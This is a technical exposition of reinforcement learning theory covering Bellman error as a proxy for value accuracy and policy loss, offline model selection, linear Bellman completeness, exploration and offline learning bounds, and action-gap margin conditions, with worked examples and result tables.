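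C_φ can also be interpreted as coverage in a simplified model. Suppose we fit the matrix that best predicts the next features from the current ones, and apply it repeatedly starting from φ₀. If the discounted sum of these predictions converges, multiplying it by 1−γ gives an average feature vector x, and C_φ = xᵀΣ⁻¹x. With closed features the predictions are exact, and C_φ equals the linear coverage of π. With a lookup table C_φ is the average squared ratio of d^π to μ, and with state aggregation it is the same quantity in the aggregated model.

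An example with one feature and one action shows how C_φ behaves. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the data contain only transitions from a starting state with feature 1 to a second state with feature b. Then Σ = 1, A = 1 − 0.9b and C_φ = 0.01/A². For b = 1, C_φ is 1. For b = 1.1, it is 100, and an error of 0.01 in the estimated reward shifts the estimated value by 1. For b = 10/9, A is zero, so every weight satisfies the equation if the reward is zero, and no amount of this data can determine the value. The ordinary concentrability coefficient is infinite in all three cases because the data contain no transition out of the second state.

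The result depends on exact linearity. With b = 1.1, a reward of 0.09 for the first transition and a reward of 0.89 on every step in the second state, the true values are 8.1 and 8.9. The weight 8.1 fits them to within 0.01, but LSTDQ returns the weight 0.09/0.01 = 9, which gives an error of 0.9 in the first state. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) cites an example by Kolter in which the projected equation's solution is arbitrarily poor.

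A second version of the theorem by Amortila and colleagues uses only matrices computed from the sample, so the coverage term can be checked in practice, but the bound is larger by a factor that grows with d. This version still bounds the error in one policy's value, not the loss of a greedy policy.

### Why single transitions overstate the squared residual

Even with perfect coverage, the average squared residual is hard to estimate. Let y = r + γ · max over b of Q(s',b) be the target from one recorded transition. Its average over next states is (TQ)(s,a), so

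E[(Q(s,a) − y)²] = (Q(s,a) − (TQ)(s,a))² + variance of y

The extra variance does not vanish with more data, and it depends on Q, so minimising the left side favours Q-functions that are flat across possible next states. In the earlier example, the action's next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. Suppose that the action itself pays nothing and that the two states pay 0 and 1 per step forever. Q* then has an error of 4.5 or −4.5 on each transition from the action, so its expected squared error is 20.25 there and zero at the two states. A Q-function that assigns 4.5 to the action and 5 to both states has squared errors of 0, 0.25 and 0.25. If the three pairs are equally common, Q* averages 6.75 and the flat function averages 0.17, even though the flat function gives the worthless state the same value as the good one.

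The double-sampling problem is that, with only one sampled next state per state-action pair, the average squared error includes the variance of the target as well as the squared Bellman residual. Two independent next states from the same pair would solve it, because the product of the two errors averages to the squared residual, but recorded data rarely contain two such samples. Fitted Q-iteration avoids the bias because its targets stay fixed during each fit, so their variance does not depend on the weights being fitted.

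A more general method uses the identity x² = max over h of (2xh − h²), where x is the expected error at a state-action pair. Because x enters linearly, one sample per pair is enough, but the algorithm has to learn h as a second function of the state and action. As Patterson and colleagues explain, restricting h to linear functions of the same features turns the objective into the projected Bellman error, so the class of functions for h determines what the algorithm minimises. Restricting h to functions of the features also solves the problem that data recorded as features may not determine the Bellman error when different states have the same features.

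### Low Bellman error and inaccurate values

In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) used deterministic simulations, which remove the need for double sampling. They still found that a low Bellman error is a poor indicator of accuracy. They evaluated fixed policies, so the relevant backup follows the given policy instead of taking a maximum.

This is partly because value errors at successive state-action pairs can cancel in the Bellman error. If Δ is the value error at a pair, the Bellman error there is Δ minus γ times the average Δ at the next pair. With γ = 0.99, a Q-function that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of 0.01, while one that is off by +1 or −1 at random has an average Bellman error of 1. In general, if the average Bellman error over the policy's own visits is 1, the average value error can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

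In one experiment, neural networks were trained to estimate a policy's values from a single run of 1,000 transitions, generated by that policy in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Bellman residual minimisation, which directly minimises the squared Bellman error, had the lowest Bellman error but the least accurate value estimates. Monte Carlo regression, which fits the observed returns, had the highest Bellman error and the most accurate value estimates.

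| Method | Mean absolute Bellman error | Mean absolute value error |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Monte Carlo regression | 2.76 | 2.75 |

Fitted Q-evaluation is fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy.

Missing data cause a worse problem. Suppose the only recorded transition goes from state 0 to state 1 with zero reward, and every true value is zero. Assigning any number K to state 0 and K/γ to state 1 gives zero Bellman error on the data. Whenever the policy can reach a state-action pair outside the data, infinitely many wrong Q-functions have zero Bellman error on the data for the same reason.

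Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with data from increasingly noisy versions of an expert policy on five simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, the mean squared Bellman error of residual minimisation fell from 0.96 on the expert's own data to 0.09 on the noisiest data, but its value error rose from 3 to 50 per cent of the average true value. On the noisiest data, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 144 but a value error of 25 per cent. It was more accurate than residual minimisation on every data set from a noisy policy. Residual minimisation can lower its objective by changing the estimates at next state-action pairs missing from the data, whereas fitted Q-evaluation holds those estimates fixed during each fit and depends on the network to generalise well.

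These experiments measured the accuracy of values, not policy loss. Errors at state-action pairs missing from the data matter for control because, unlike an error shared by all actions, they can differ between actions, as in the example with the worthless state.

### Low Bellman error and policy loss

In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin measured the policy loss directly on 100 random problems, each with 30 states, 4 actions, 2 possible next states per state-action pair, and γ = 0.99. Each state had 8 binary features, 3 of them on. Each policy was a softmax over linear scores, so it chose high-scoring actions more often. One algorithm maximised the policy's average value, and the other minimised the average Bellman residual of the policy's own value function. Both used exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor double sampling could affect the comparison.

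For the residual method, the loss is at most C*/(1−γ) times the average residual, where C* is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's visitation distribution to the sampling distribution. The data need not cover the learned policy because applying T to a policy's true value function never lowers it.

With uniform sampling, direct maximisation reduced the loss more than residual minimisation did, sometimes while the residual rose. The experimenters then made the agent start in one fixed state and mixed samples of that state with samples of states the optimal policy visits, which gave values of C* from 1 to 25. Direct maximisation was insensitive to C*. Residual minimisation matched it at C* = 1 but got worse as C* grew, until its policy was no better than the initial one, even though it consistently attained the lower residual.

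### When Bellman error does select good policies

Offline model selection means choosing among trained Q-functions using recorded data alone. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier failures of the Bellman error had identifiable causes. They proved that if every state-action pair has probability at least ψ in the data, and the estimated root-mean-square residual is at most ε with an estimation error of at most e, then the loss is at most 2(ε + e)/(ψ(1−γ)²). The guarantee is not useful if the residual estimate is poor, the data lack variety, or every candidate has a large residual.

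A toy problem with four states illustrates the last of these. The candidates were Q* and 29 Q-functions from fitted Q-iteration. Among the candidates with high Bellman error, the one with the smallest error had a return of 0.185, while the highest return was 0.953. Once candidates with low Bellman error were included, the top choices were all close to optimal.

To remove the variance term, Zitovsky and colleagues' method, Supervised Bellman Validation, fits a regression to the targets of each candidate Q to estimate TQ, then compares Q with this estimate on held-out data. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had objected that such a regression needs its own choice of function class, which creates another model-selection problem. Zitovsky and colleagues answered that this is an ordinary supervised-learning problem, so the function class can be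 chosen using held-out error.

Tests of the method used recorded data from four Atari games, with three data sets per game and 100 Q-networks per data set. The table gives the average return of each method's top five choices, scaled so that the worst possible five score 0 and the best possible five score 100.

| Selection method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Bellman Validation | 95 | 81 | 69 | 65 |
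| Squared error from single transitions | 87 | 64 | 60 | 47 |
| Importance sampling | 66 | 37 | 43 | 24 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (one data set per game) | 98 | 41 | 53 | 34 |

Supervised Bellman Validation was the only method that did well on both smaller problems, bicycle balancing and a noisy simulation of mobile health care. On Atari, it chose candidates much worse than the best available when the candidates included only small networks. Those networks all had large Bellman errors.

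The result from Zitovsky and colleagues is consistent with that of Fujimoto and colleagues, who showed that no measure computed from incomplete data can rank arbitrary Q-functions by accuracy. Zitovsky and colleagues needed only to find a good greedy policy among candidates that ordinary training had produced. A ranking can do that without guaranteeing how good the chosen policy is, and on Atari nobody can verify that ψ is large enough for the theorem to bound the loss.

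Other selection methods assume less about coverage or the features. BVFT runs a tournament between candidates, grouping state-action pairs for which the candidates predict similar values so that it can use the stability of state aggregation. Its error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), as *Oracle Inequalities* notes, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For evaluating a fixed policy π, LSTDQ can also compare two candidates by using their predictions as features. If one candidate is exactly Q^π, then Q^π is linear in these features, and LSTDQ can recover it without any closure assumption. Amortila and colleagues mention offline model selection as an important use of LSTDQ for this reason, and their coverage coefficient determines how much data the comparison needs.

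## Theorems for features closed under Bellman backups

LSTDQ can evaluate a fixed policy without assuming closure. Finding a good policy is harder because the backup then contains a maximum over actions, and most theorems that guarantee success assume that the features are closed, or nearly closed, under Bellman backups.

### Inherent Bellman error and completeness

The theorems below use a horizon of H steps without discounting, and the features φ_h and the weights θ_h can differ from step to step. The backup T turns a Q-function for step h+1 into one for step h. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, define the inherent Bellman error I as the largest value over the steps h of

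sup over θ_{h+1} · inf over θ_h · sup over (s,a) of | φ_h(s,a)·θ_h − (TQ_{θ_{h+1}})(s,a) |

where the dots only separate the three operations and Q_θ is the linear Q-function with weights θ. In words, it is the error of the best fit to the backup that is hardest to fit, measured at the worst state-action pair. The weights range only over Q-functions whose values stay within a fixed bound, here 1. Without such a bound, multiplying θ_{h+1} by a large number would inflate the error without limit.

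Linear Bellman completeness means I = 0. The backup of the zero function is the reward, so the rewards must be linear in the features. Backing up from the last step to the first then produces Q* at every step, so Q* is linear too. Completeness therefore implies realizability, but the converse is false.

A two-step problem illustrates both cases. At step 1 the agent goes left to state L or right to state R and receives no reward. Each state has a single action, which gives a reward of 0.4 in L and 0.8 in R. Suppose the only feature equals 1 for going left and 2 for going right at step 1, and 1 in L and 2 in R at step 2. The backup of a step-2 weight θ is θ for going left and 2θ for going right, which is linear in the feature with the same weight θ. The feature is complete, and Q* has weight 0.4 at both steps.

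Adding a second feature at step 2, equal to 1 in L and 0 in R, keeps Q* linear, with weight zero on the new feature. But the step-2 weights can now give L and R any two values, such as 1 and −1. The backup of that Q-function is 1 for going left and −1 for going right, while the single feature at step 1 can only produce estimates of the form w and 2w. The best choice is w = 0, which is off by 1 at both state-action pairs. The inherent Bellman error therefore rises from 0 to 1, the largest it can be in this problem, because the zero estimate is within 1 of every backup.

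Adding features can break completeness, because it enlarges both the set of functions that can fit a backup and the set of functions whose backups must be fit. Only the first set matters for realizability, so extra features never harm it. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) lists this sensitivity to added features as a drawback of completeness. The drawback is awkward because adding features is the obvious remedy for a poor fit. Sometimes adding features does restore completeness. In the example, a matching feature at step 1, equal to 1 for going left and 0 for going right, restores it because both steps then amount to lookup tables.

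The maximum over actions also makes closure harder to satisfy. If one state has two actions with features 1 and −1, its estimated value is |θ|. If another state has one action with feature 1, its estimated value is θ. When one state-action pair at an earlier step leads to the first state and another pair leads to the second, closure requires a weight w that gives |θ| for the first pair and θ for the second. With one feature, no choice of feature values for these pairs allows this for both positive and negative θ.

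### Linear MDPs and other neighbouring assumptions

A stronger assumption removes the difficulty with the maximum altogether. In a linear MDP, the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in the features:

r_h(s,a) = φ_h(s,a)·θ_h and P_h(s'|s,a) = φ_h(s,a)·μ_h(s')

where μ_h(s') is an unknown vector for each next state s'. The backup of any function with state values V, linear or not, is then

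φ_h(s,a) · [ θ_h + Σ over s' of μ_h(s') V(s') ]

which is linear in φ_h. Every policy's Q-function is therefore linear as well, a property that Eaton and colleagues use in their analysis. A lookup table always satisfies the assumption. The complete version of the two-step example does not. Going left leads to L with certainty and has feature 1, so μ(L) would have to be 1, and going right, with feature 2, would then lead to L with probability 2.

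Zanette and colleagues give an example in which completeness needs far fewer features than a linear MDP. An agent starts in the middle of a chain of states and can move left, move right or stay. It can receive a reward only at the last step, and only if it has moved in the same direction throughout. Each step has two features, one for moving right after only moving right, and one for moving left after only moving left. Every other state-action pair has features (0, 0). The backup of weights (θ₁, θ₂) has weights (max{0, θ₁}, max{0, θ₂}), because an agent that has only moved right can either continue or get no reward, and likewise for left. Two features are thus complete for a chain of any length. A linear MDP would need about as many features as there are states, because the transition matrix for always staying put is the identity, whose rank is the number of states.

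Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* that completeness also covers the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control theory model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Another common assumption, that every policy's Q-function is linear, neither implies completeness nor follows from it, because completeness concerns greedy backups of all linear functions, including those that are not the value of any policy. One could also require closure under the backups of every policy. Golowich and Moitra (2024) note in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if each state has two distinct feature vectors, this requirement is equivalent to assuming a linear MDP.

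### Why fitted Q-iteration works under completeness

In fitted Q-iteration with a finite horizon, the regression targets at step h have mean (TQ̂)(s,a) at each pair (s,a), where Q̂ is the estimate for step h+1. Since Q̂ is linear, completeness guarantees that this mean equals φ_h(s,a)·w for some w. The regression is therefore well specified, meaning that the function class contains the true relationship, and more data bring the estimate as close to the backup as we like.

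Without completeness, errors can compound from step to step. In a well-known example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1996, two states have features 1 and 2. Each has one action, which leads to the second state and gives a reward that averages zero. All true values are zero, so Q* is linear. If the weight at step h+1 is θ, the target at step h is 2θ in both states. With equal amounts of data from the two, least squares minimises (w − 2θ)² + (2w − 2θ)², which gives w = 1.2θ. If noisy rewards leave an error of 0.001 in the last weight, the error grows to about 9 after 50 more backups.

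When the features are nearly complete, each step adds a bounded error. Some linear function g is within I of the backup TQ̂ everywhere, so the average targets are g + Δ, where |Δ| ≤ I. Least squares returns g, plus its fit to Δ, plus its fit to the noise. The fit to Δ has root-mean-square at most I over the data, so by the inequality used earlier for linear coverage, its size at a state-action pair with features x is at most √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) · I.

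The average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over the data is exactly d, provided that Σ is invertible, so no data set can keep this quantity below d at every pair. A classical result in experimental design, due to Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, implies that some choice of pairs keeps it at d or less everywhere. With data of that quality, each step's Bellman error is at most (1 + √d)·I plus a noise term that shrinks as 1/√n for n transitions per step. The direct argument for finite horizons limits the loss to 2H times the Bellman error, so

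loss ≤ 2H(1 + √d) · I + noise

If no return exceeds 1 and the noise is negligible, the loss is at most 0.1 for d = 16, H = 10 and I = 0.001.

This argument assumes that Q̂ remains linear and within the bound in the definition of I. Implementations often clip each estimate to the range of possible returns, but clipping state by state makes the function non-linear, so I does not bound the error in fitting the clipped function's backup. Zanette and colleagues instead constrain the weights, which keeps the function linear and its values in range.

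The loss grows linearly with I, and no analysis can improve on that in general. One example has a single state and two actions, both with feature 1, whose rewards are c + I and c − I at every step. The backup of a weight θ is θ + c ± I, which is within I of the constant θ + c, so the inherent Bellman error is I. Every linear Q-function gives the two actions the same estimate, so the greedy policy may always take the worse one and lose 2HI over the episode.

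Golowich and Moitra credit Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári with the general result for fitted value iteration: when the data cover the whole state space, the loss is at most I times a polynomial in d and H. Without completeness, fitted Q-iteration diverges on some examples but not all, so completeness is not strictly necessary, though some papers call it that. State aggregation on fixed data never diverges, even when its inherent Bellman error is large.

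### Learning by exploration

An agent that gathers its own data has to reach good coverage without knowing in advance which actions lead there. Zanette and colleagues measure its performance by the regret, the sum of the policy losses over K episodes. Their algorithm, ELEANOR, satisfies with high probability

regret ≤ Õ( Σ over h of d_h √K + Σ over h of √d_h · I · K )

where d_h is the number of features at step h, Õ hides constants and logarithms, and no policy's Q-values exceed 1 in size. Suppose there are d features at every step. A policy drawn at random from the K episodes then has an average loss of about Hd/√K + H√d·I. The first term vanishes as the agent gathers experience and the second does not. With d = 16, H = 10 and I = 0.001, the second term is 0.04, and the first falls to the same size after 16 million episodes, if we set the hidden factors to 1.

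The second term has the same H√d·I form as the loss of fitted Q-iteration on ideally spread data. Up to the hidden factors, exploration therefore does not increase the loss from imperfect closure, even though an exploring agent may learn from very uneven data and make large errors on unfamiliar features. These errors cannot persist because the agent makes them only when it chooses an unfamiliar action, and trying that action reveals the correct value in that direction.

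Zanette and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can remove the factor √d. The guarantee is empty once I reaches about 1/√d. For d = 100, that is 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible value.

The usual way to make an agent explore is to add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. This works in linear MDPs, where the backup of any function is linear. Under completeness alone, the bonus makes the Q-function non-linear, so its backup can leave the linear class and the errors can again grow exponentially with the horizon. ELEANOR changes the weights instead of adding a bonus to each state, which keeps every Q-function it considers linear. It lets the weights at each step move within a confidence region around the least-squares solution, and searches over all steps jointly for the weights that give the starting state the highest value. The resulting estimates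 are optimistic only at the start of the episode, which is all the proof needs.

### From enough samples to a feasible computation

ELEANOR's joint search is a non-convex optimisation problem, and Zanette and colleagues left open whether anyone could solve it efficiently. The other algorithms that need only polynomially many samples under completeness have the same difficulty. When Q* is known only to be linear, learning is provably computationally hard under standard assumptions. Under completeness, researchers have found neither a general efficient algorithm nor a proof of hardness.

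Zanette and other colleagues had an efficient algorithm, FRANCIS, in 2020, but it needs every direction in feature space to be reachable by some policy. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, removed that requirement. They constructed exploration bonuses whose backups are linear, so that bonuses become compatible with completeness after all. Their algorithm adds these bonuses to policy search by dynamic programming, which builds a policy from the last step backwards by estimating the value of the part already built. With A actions, it finds a policy with loss at most ε using

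(HdA/ε)^O(A)

samples and a similar amount of computation. For any fixed number of actions this is polynomial in H, d and 1/ε, but the exponent grows with A. With H = d = 10 and ε = 0.1, and with the constant in the exponent set to 1, the formula gives 4 million for two actions and 10^40 for ten. Golowich and Moitra describe this dependence as unusual in reinforcement learning and leave open whether it is avoidable.

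The theorem also assumes that any linear Q-function with bounded values has a weight vector of bounded length. Completeness does not guarantee this, and backups can lengthen the weight vector even with a lookup table. For example, if 100 state-action pairs all lead to one state with value 1, one backup can turn a weight vector of length 1 for that state into a vector of 100 ones, which has length 10.

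Wu and colleagues avoided the assumption for problems with deterministic transitions, where each action leads to a single next state but the rewards and the initial state can still be random. Their algorithm handles large action sets, but it relies on a subroutine that maximises φ(s,a)·θ over all states and actions, which may be infeasible in a large problem.

The two-phase algorithm in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) replaces it with a search over the actions of one state at a time, which is trivial when there are few enough actions to list.

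The exploration phase goes through the steps in order and finds the directions in feature space that the agent can reach at each one. At step h, the algorithm picks a direction θ perpendicular to all those found so far and runs fitted Q-iteration with φ_h·θ, or its negative, as the only reward. If the resulting policy often produces features outside the known subspace, the algorithm adds a new direction, which can happen at most d times. If the policies for all the remaining directions rarely leave the subspace, no other policy leaves it often, and the algorithm moves to the next step.

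That last inference depends on deterministic transitions. The invented rewards and the next states contain no noise, so least squares recovers each backup exactly wherever the earlier data span the reachable directions. The resulting policy is then optimal for the invented reward from nearly every initial state, and no approximation error accumulates from step to step. The number of initial states the algorithm must sample follows from a counting argument. Among n+1 independent draws of a d-dimensional vector, at most d can lie outside the span of the others, so the probability that the last draw is outside their span is at most d/(n+1), or 1 per cent for d = 10 and n = 999.

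In the second phase, the algorithm estimates the weights of the real rewards by regression and runs fitted Q-iteration with the estimated rewards. Only the reward weights need a bound, so the weights of the Q-functions can have very large norms. With probability 1 − δ, the final policy loses at most ε on average, and both the number of episodes and the computation are polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, regardless of the number of actions.

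Mhammedi and colleagues say it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for random transitions and many actions. Their theorem and the one for few actions also assume I = 0. The algorithm for deterministic transitions relies on regressions with exact solutions, so its proof does not carry over directly to features that are only nearly closed, and practical features are rarely exactly closed.

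### Learning from a fixed data set

Often the agent cannot explore, and the data come from reasonably good earlier policies. Golowich and Moitra's offline paper gives the example of driving, where one shouldn't expect many recordings of cars going off a cliff. Fitted Q-iteration can then fail even with complete features, because the estimate for an action with little data may by chance be far too high, and the greedy policy tends to choose such actions.

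The offline theorem needs good coverage only of the policy that the learner is to compete with. Let Σ_h be the sum of φφᵀ over the transitions recorded at step h, divided by the total number n of transitions, and let x_h be the average feature vector that a policy π produces at step h. The coverage of π is

C(π) = Σ over h of √( x_hᵀ Σ_h⁻¹ x_h )

so it adds up the square roots of linear coverage terms, one for each step. Golowich and Moitra give an algorithm whose output π̂ satisfies, for every policy π,

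E[ V^π − V^π̂ ] ≤ C(π) · poly(d,H) · ( √I + 1/√n )

where poly(d,H) is a polynomial in d and H, and the values are those at the initial state. The computation is polynomial in d, H and n. If the data cover an optimal policy well, the bound limits the policy loss itself. Even for I = 0, this was the first guarantee under completeness that required coverage of a single policy only.

The polynomial factors are large. In the formal version, √I is multiplied by d^(3/2)·B·H·(H + C(π)) and a logarithm, where B bounds the length of the weights. With d = H = 10, B = 1 and C(π) = 10, the product is about 6,300, leaving out the logarithm and an unstated constant. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible loss is 10, and I has to be below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for this term to be below 1.

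#### Where the square root comes from

The algorithm is pessimistic. For each policy it considers, it solves a convex program to find the linear Q-functions that agree with the data and give the policy the lowest starting value. It then shifts towards policies that do well on these low estimates. This requires the backup of a linear Q-function to be linear when the next action comes from the policy under consideration, not only when it is the maximising action.

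Under exact completeness, this follows for any greedy policy of a linear Q-function by taking a derivative. For every weight vector w, the average over s' of max_{a'} φ(s',a')·w is linear in φ(s,a). The derivative of the maximum with respect to w is the feature vector of the maximising action, so the average feature vector of the greedy next action is also linear in φ(s,a). The average of any linear Q-function at that action is therefore linear in φ(s,a) as well.

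If I is positive, the average maximum is only within I of a linear function, and two functions that differ slightly can have very different derivatives. Golowich and Moitra therefore add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the weights before choosing the greedy action. The noise averages the derivative over nearby weights, which reduces the derivative's error to about I/σ, but it also makes the agent choose worse actions, which adds a loss of about σ. The sum I/σ + σ is smallest at σ = √I, where it equals 2√I. With I = 0.0001, the best σ is 0.01 and the sum is 0.02, while σ = 0.001 gives about 0.1.

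#### A lower bound from two features

No offline algorithm can avoid the dependence on √I. Golowich and Moitra prove that for any I between 0 and 1, any sample size n and any offline algorithm, there is a problem with two steps, two features and four actions in which the algorithm's policy earns less than some policy whose coverage is bounded by a constant. The gap is at least a constant times (√I + 1/√n), and more data shrinks only the 1/√n term.

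A simplified version with two actions illustrates the difficulty. Step 1 gives no reward and leads to either state x or state x′, but the data do not determine which. At step 2 the reward is linear, with weights (1, 1) or (−1, 1). All the features recorded at step 2 are multiples of (0, 1), so the data determine the second weight but not the sign of the first. With I = 0.01, the possibilities are as follows.

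| State | Action | Features | Reward for weights (1, 1) | Reward for weights (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | left | (1, 0.995) | 1.995 | −0.005 |
| x | right | (−1, 1.005) | 0.005 | 2.005 |
| x′ | left | (1, 1.005) | 2.005 | 0.005 |
| x′ | right | (−1, 0.995) | −0.005 | 1.995 |

Choosing left or right at random produces average features of (0, 1), which the data cover, and earns 1 on average in every case. A learner that relies on the one known weight picks the action with the larger second feature, so it goes right in x and left in x′. If the state is x and the weights are (1, 1), or the state is x′ and the weights are (−1, 1), it earns 0.005, almost 1 less than the random policy.

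Each action's features differ by only 0.01 between x and x′, so the inherent Bellman error stays small even though step 1 does not distinguish the two states. This difference still flips the greedy action and therefore the sign of the first feature, which has a hundred times the effect.

In this simplified problem, a learner can avoid the loss by choosing at random. Golowich and Moitra rule that out in general by adding a sequence of about 1/√I more states, along which the second features of the two actions move further apart until they differ by about √I. At that end, choosing at random gives up a known advantage of about √I, so the learner has to be nearly greedy. Near the start, it has to be nearly random. Neighbouring states are almost interchangeable, as x and x′ are, so the learner cannot safely behave very differently in them. But to go from nearly random to nearly greedy over about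 1/√I states, it must change its behaviour by at least about √I between some pair of neighbours, and this is the scale of the loss.

With exploration, the loss grows only linearly with I. An exploring agent in the simplified problem would try left and right a few times and learn the sign of the first weight. When I = 0.0001, the linear rate is 0.0001 and the square-root rate is 0.01, before factors of d and H.

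#### The case of an optimal comparison policy

In the lower-bound construction, the comparison policy is not optimal. In the simplified version, an optimal policy would always pick the action whose first feature has the right sign, but no data cover that action. The lower bound therefore leaves open the case that matters most for policy loss, where the data cover an optimal policy well. The upper bound still grows with √I in that case, and Golowich and Moitra ask whether a better algorithm could achieve linear growth in I or whether a similar lower bound holds.

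The question still appears to be open. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists offline learning with imperfect function classes and partial coverage as a frontier problem. It describes existing theory as treating the two difficulties separately, although Golowich and Moitra's bound handles both at once for linear features. According to the survey, the optimal case is hard to settle because errors in the function class change which states matter for the optimal policy, and therefore which coverage the learner needs.

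## Theorems that ask for good behaviour only near the optimal Q-function

Linear Bellman completeness restricts the backup of every linear Q-function, including many that no sensible algorithm would produce. Other theorems assume good behaviour only near Q*. They may assume that the learned Q-function is close to Q*, that some linear Q-function is close to Q* whether or not the algorithm finds it, or that the features are almost closed under backups of Q-functions close to the solution.

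### Estimates closer than half the action gap

Let ρ be the smallest positive value of V*(s) − Q*(s,a) over all states and actions, which is the least that any inferior action costs. If Q is within ε of Q* everywhere and ε < ρ/2, the greedy policy is exactly optimal. To see why, take any state s, an optimal action a and an inferior action b. Then

Q(s,b) ≤ Q*(s,b) + ε ≤ Q*(s,a) − ρ + ε < Q*(s,a) − ε ≤ Q(s,a)

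so an inferior action never has the highest estimate. In the one-state problem with rewards 1 and 0.9, the gap is 0.1, and any error below 0.05 is harmless. The general bound 2ε/(1−γ) still allows a loss of nearly 1 there. At exactly 0.05 the lemma fails, because both estimates can be 9.95.

Both ρ and ε depend on Q*, but a variant of the lemma can be checked without knowing Q*. If the largest residual of Q is δ, then Q is within e = δ/(1−γ) of Q*. If the top action in state s leads every other action by more than 2e in Q, then it is optimal in s, by the same chain of inequalities with Q and Q* exchanged. For example, estimates of 10.03 and 9.93 in the one-state problem have δ = 0.003 and e = 0.03. The lead of 0.1 exceeds 0.06, so A is optimal. The check needs the largest residual over all state-action pairs, which is rarely available in large problems. Where it is available, the check can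 identify an optimal action in some states even if it can't in others.

### When small gaps are rare

In a problem with a million states, two actions may be almost tied in just one of them. Then ρ is tiny, although the tie hardly matters if the agent seldom visits that state. The policy loss is

loss = average of [ V*(s) − Q*(s,π(s)) ] / (1−γ)

where the average runs over the states that the learned policy π visits, weighted by discounted time. An estimate within ε of Q* can mislead the agent only in states whose gap is at most 2ε, and each mistake costs at most 2ε. A margin condition limits how common such states are. Suppose that states with a gap between 0 and t receive at most a share M·t^α of the visits, for every t. Then

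loss ≤ 2ε · M(2ε)^α / (1−γ)

With M = α = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.004, compared with 0.2 from the general bound. Halving the error divides the tighter bound by four.

Margin conditions come from classification theory. In *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) credit Farahmand (2011) with observing that action gaps make greedy policies more stable. They credit Hu and colleagues with the corresponding guarantees for offline learning, where the policy loss can shrink faster than the error in the Q-function.

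A learned Q-function provides little evidence about whether the margin condition holds. If Q is within ε of Q*, each estimated gap can be off by up to 2ε, so a histogram of estimated gaps is unreliable below that scale, and the gaps below 2ε are the ones that determine the loss.

### Continuous actions

If the action is a real number, such as a price or an order quantity, and Q* is continuous in it, then actions arbitrarily close to the best one are arbitrarily close in value. The gap is therefore zero. Wang and colleagues replace it with a growth condition:

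V*(s) − Q*(s,a) ≥ g(s) · D^p

where D is the distance from a to the nearest optimal action and g(s) measures how sharply the value falls in state s. A peak shaped like a parabola has p = 2.

They also assume that the error Δ = Q − Q* varies smoothly with the action, meaning that |Δ(s,a) − Δ(s,b)| ≤ Λ|a − b|^q for some Λ that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of samples n.

The proof combines these two assumptions. Suppose the greedy action is at distance D from the nearest optimal action. The error must favour the greedy action by at least as much as the action loses, so the loss is at most ΛD^q. By the growth condition it is at least gD^p. For p > q, this gives D ≤ (Λ/g)^(1/(p−q)), and therefore

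loss in state s ≤ Λ^(p/(p−q)) / g(s)^(q/(p−q))

For p = 2 and q = 1 this is Λ²/g(s).

For example, suppose the true value of an action a between 0 and 1 is −(a − 0.5)², and the estimate adds an error of 0.01a. The greedy action moves from 0.5 to 0.505, which loses only 0.000025. A jagged error that also stays within 0.01 can lower the estimate at 0.5 by 0.01 and raise it by 0.01 at about 0.64. The two actions then tie, and the greedy policy could lose 0.02, which is 800 times as much.

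Some states may have almost flat peaks, where g(s) is close to zero. Wang and colleagues assume that the share of states with g(s) ≤ t is at most a constant times t^(1/m). For example, g(s) = s³ with s uniform between 0 and 1 has m = 3. The expected loss then shrinks at the rate

n^(−min{ p/(2(p−q)), (m+1)/(2m) })

with an extra factor log n when the two exponents are equal. The first exponent comes from the formula above. The second comes from the flat states, where the loss can be of order 1/√n but which make up a share of only about n^(−1/(2m)).

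| Peak shape p | Smoothness of the error q | Flat states | Loss shrinks as | Data needed for a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (no smoothness) | none | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 2 | 1 | m = 3 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| 4 | 1 | none | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| 2 | 1 | none | n^(−1) | 10 times |

In general, no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than a logarithmic factor. In the hard problems that Wang and colleagues construct, the agent acts only once and the best action depends on the sign of a parameter of size about 1/√n. No method can reliably determine that sign from n samples.

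The theorem applies to any method of estimating Q* if the error shrinks as 1/√n everywhere. With fixed linear features, this requires Q* to be linear in the features (realizability), because otherwise the error cannot shrink to zero. Under realizability, the error is φ(s,a)·(θ − θ*), where θ and θ* are the weights of the estimate and of Q*. This error is as smooth in the action as the features are, and q = 1 if the features change with the action at a bounded rate.

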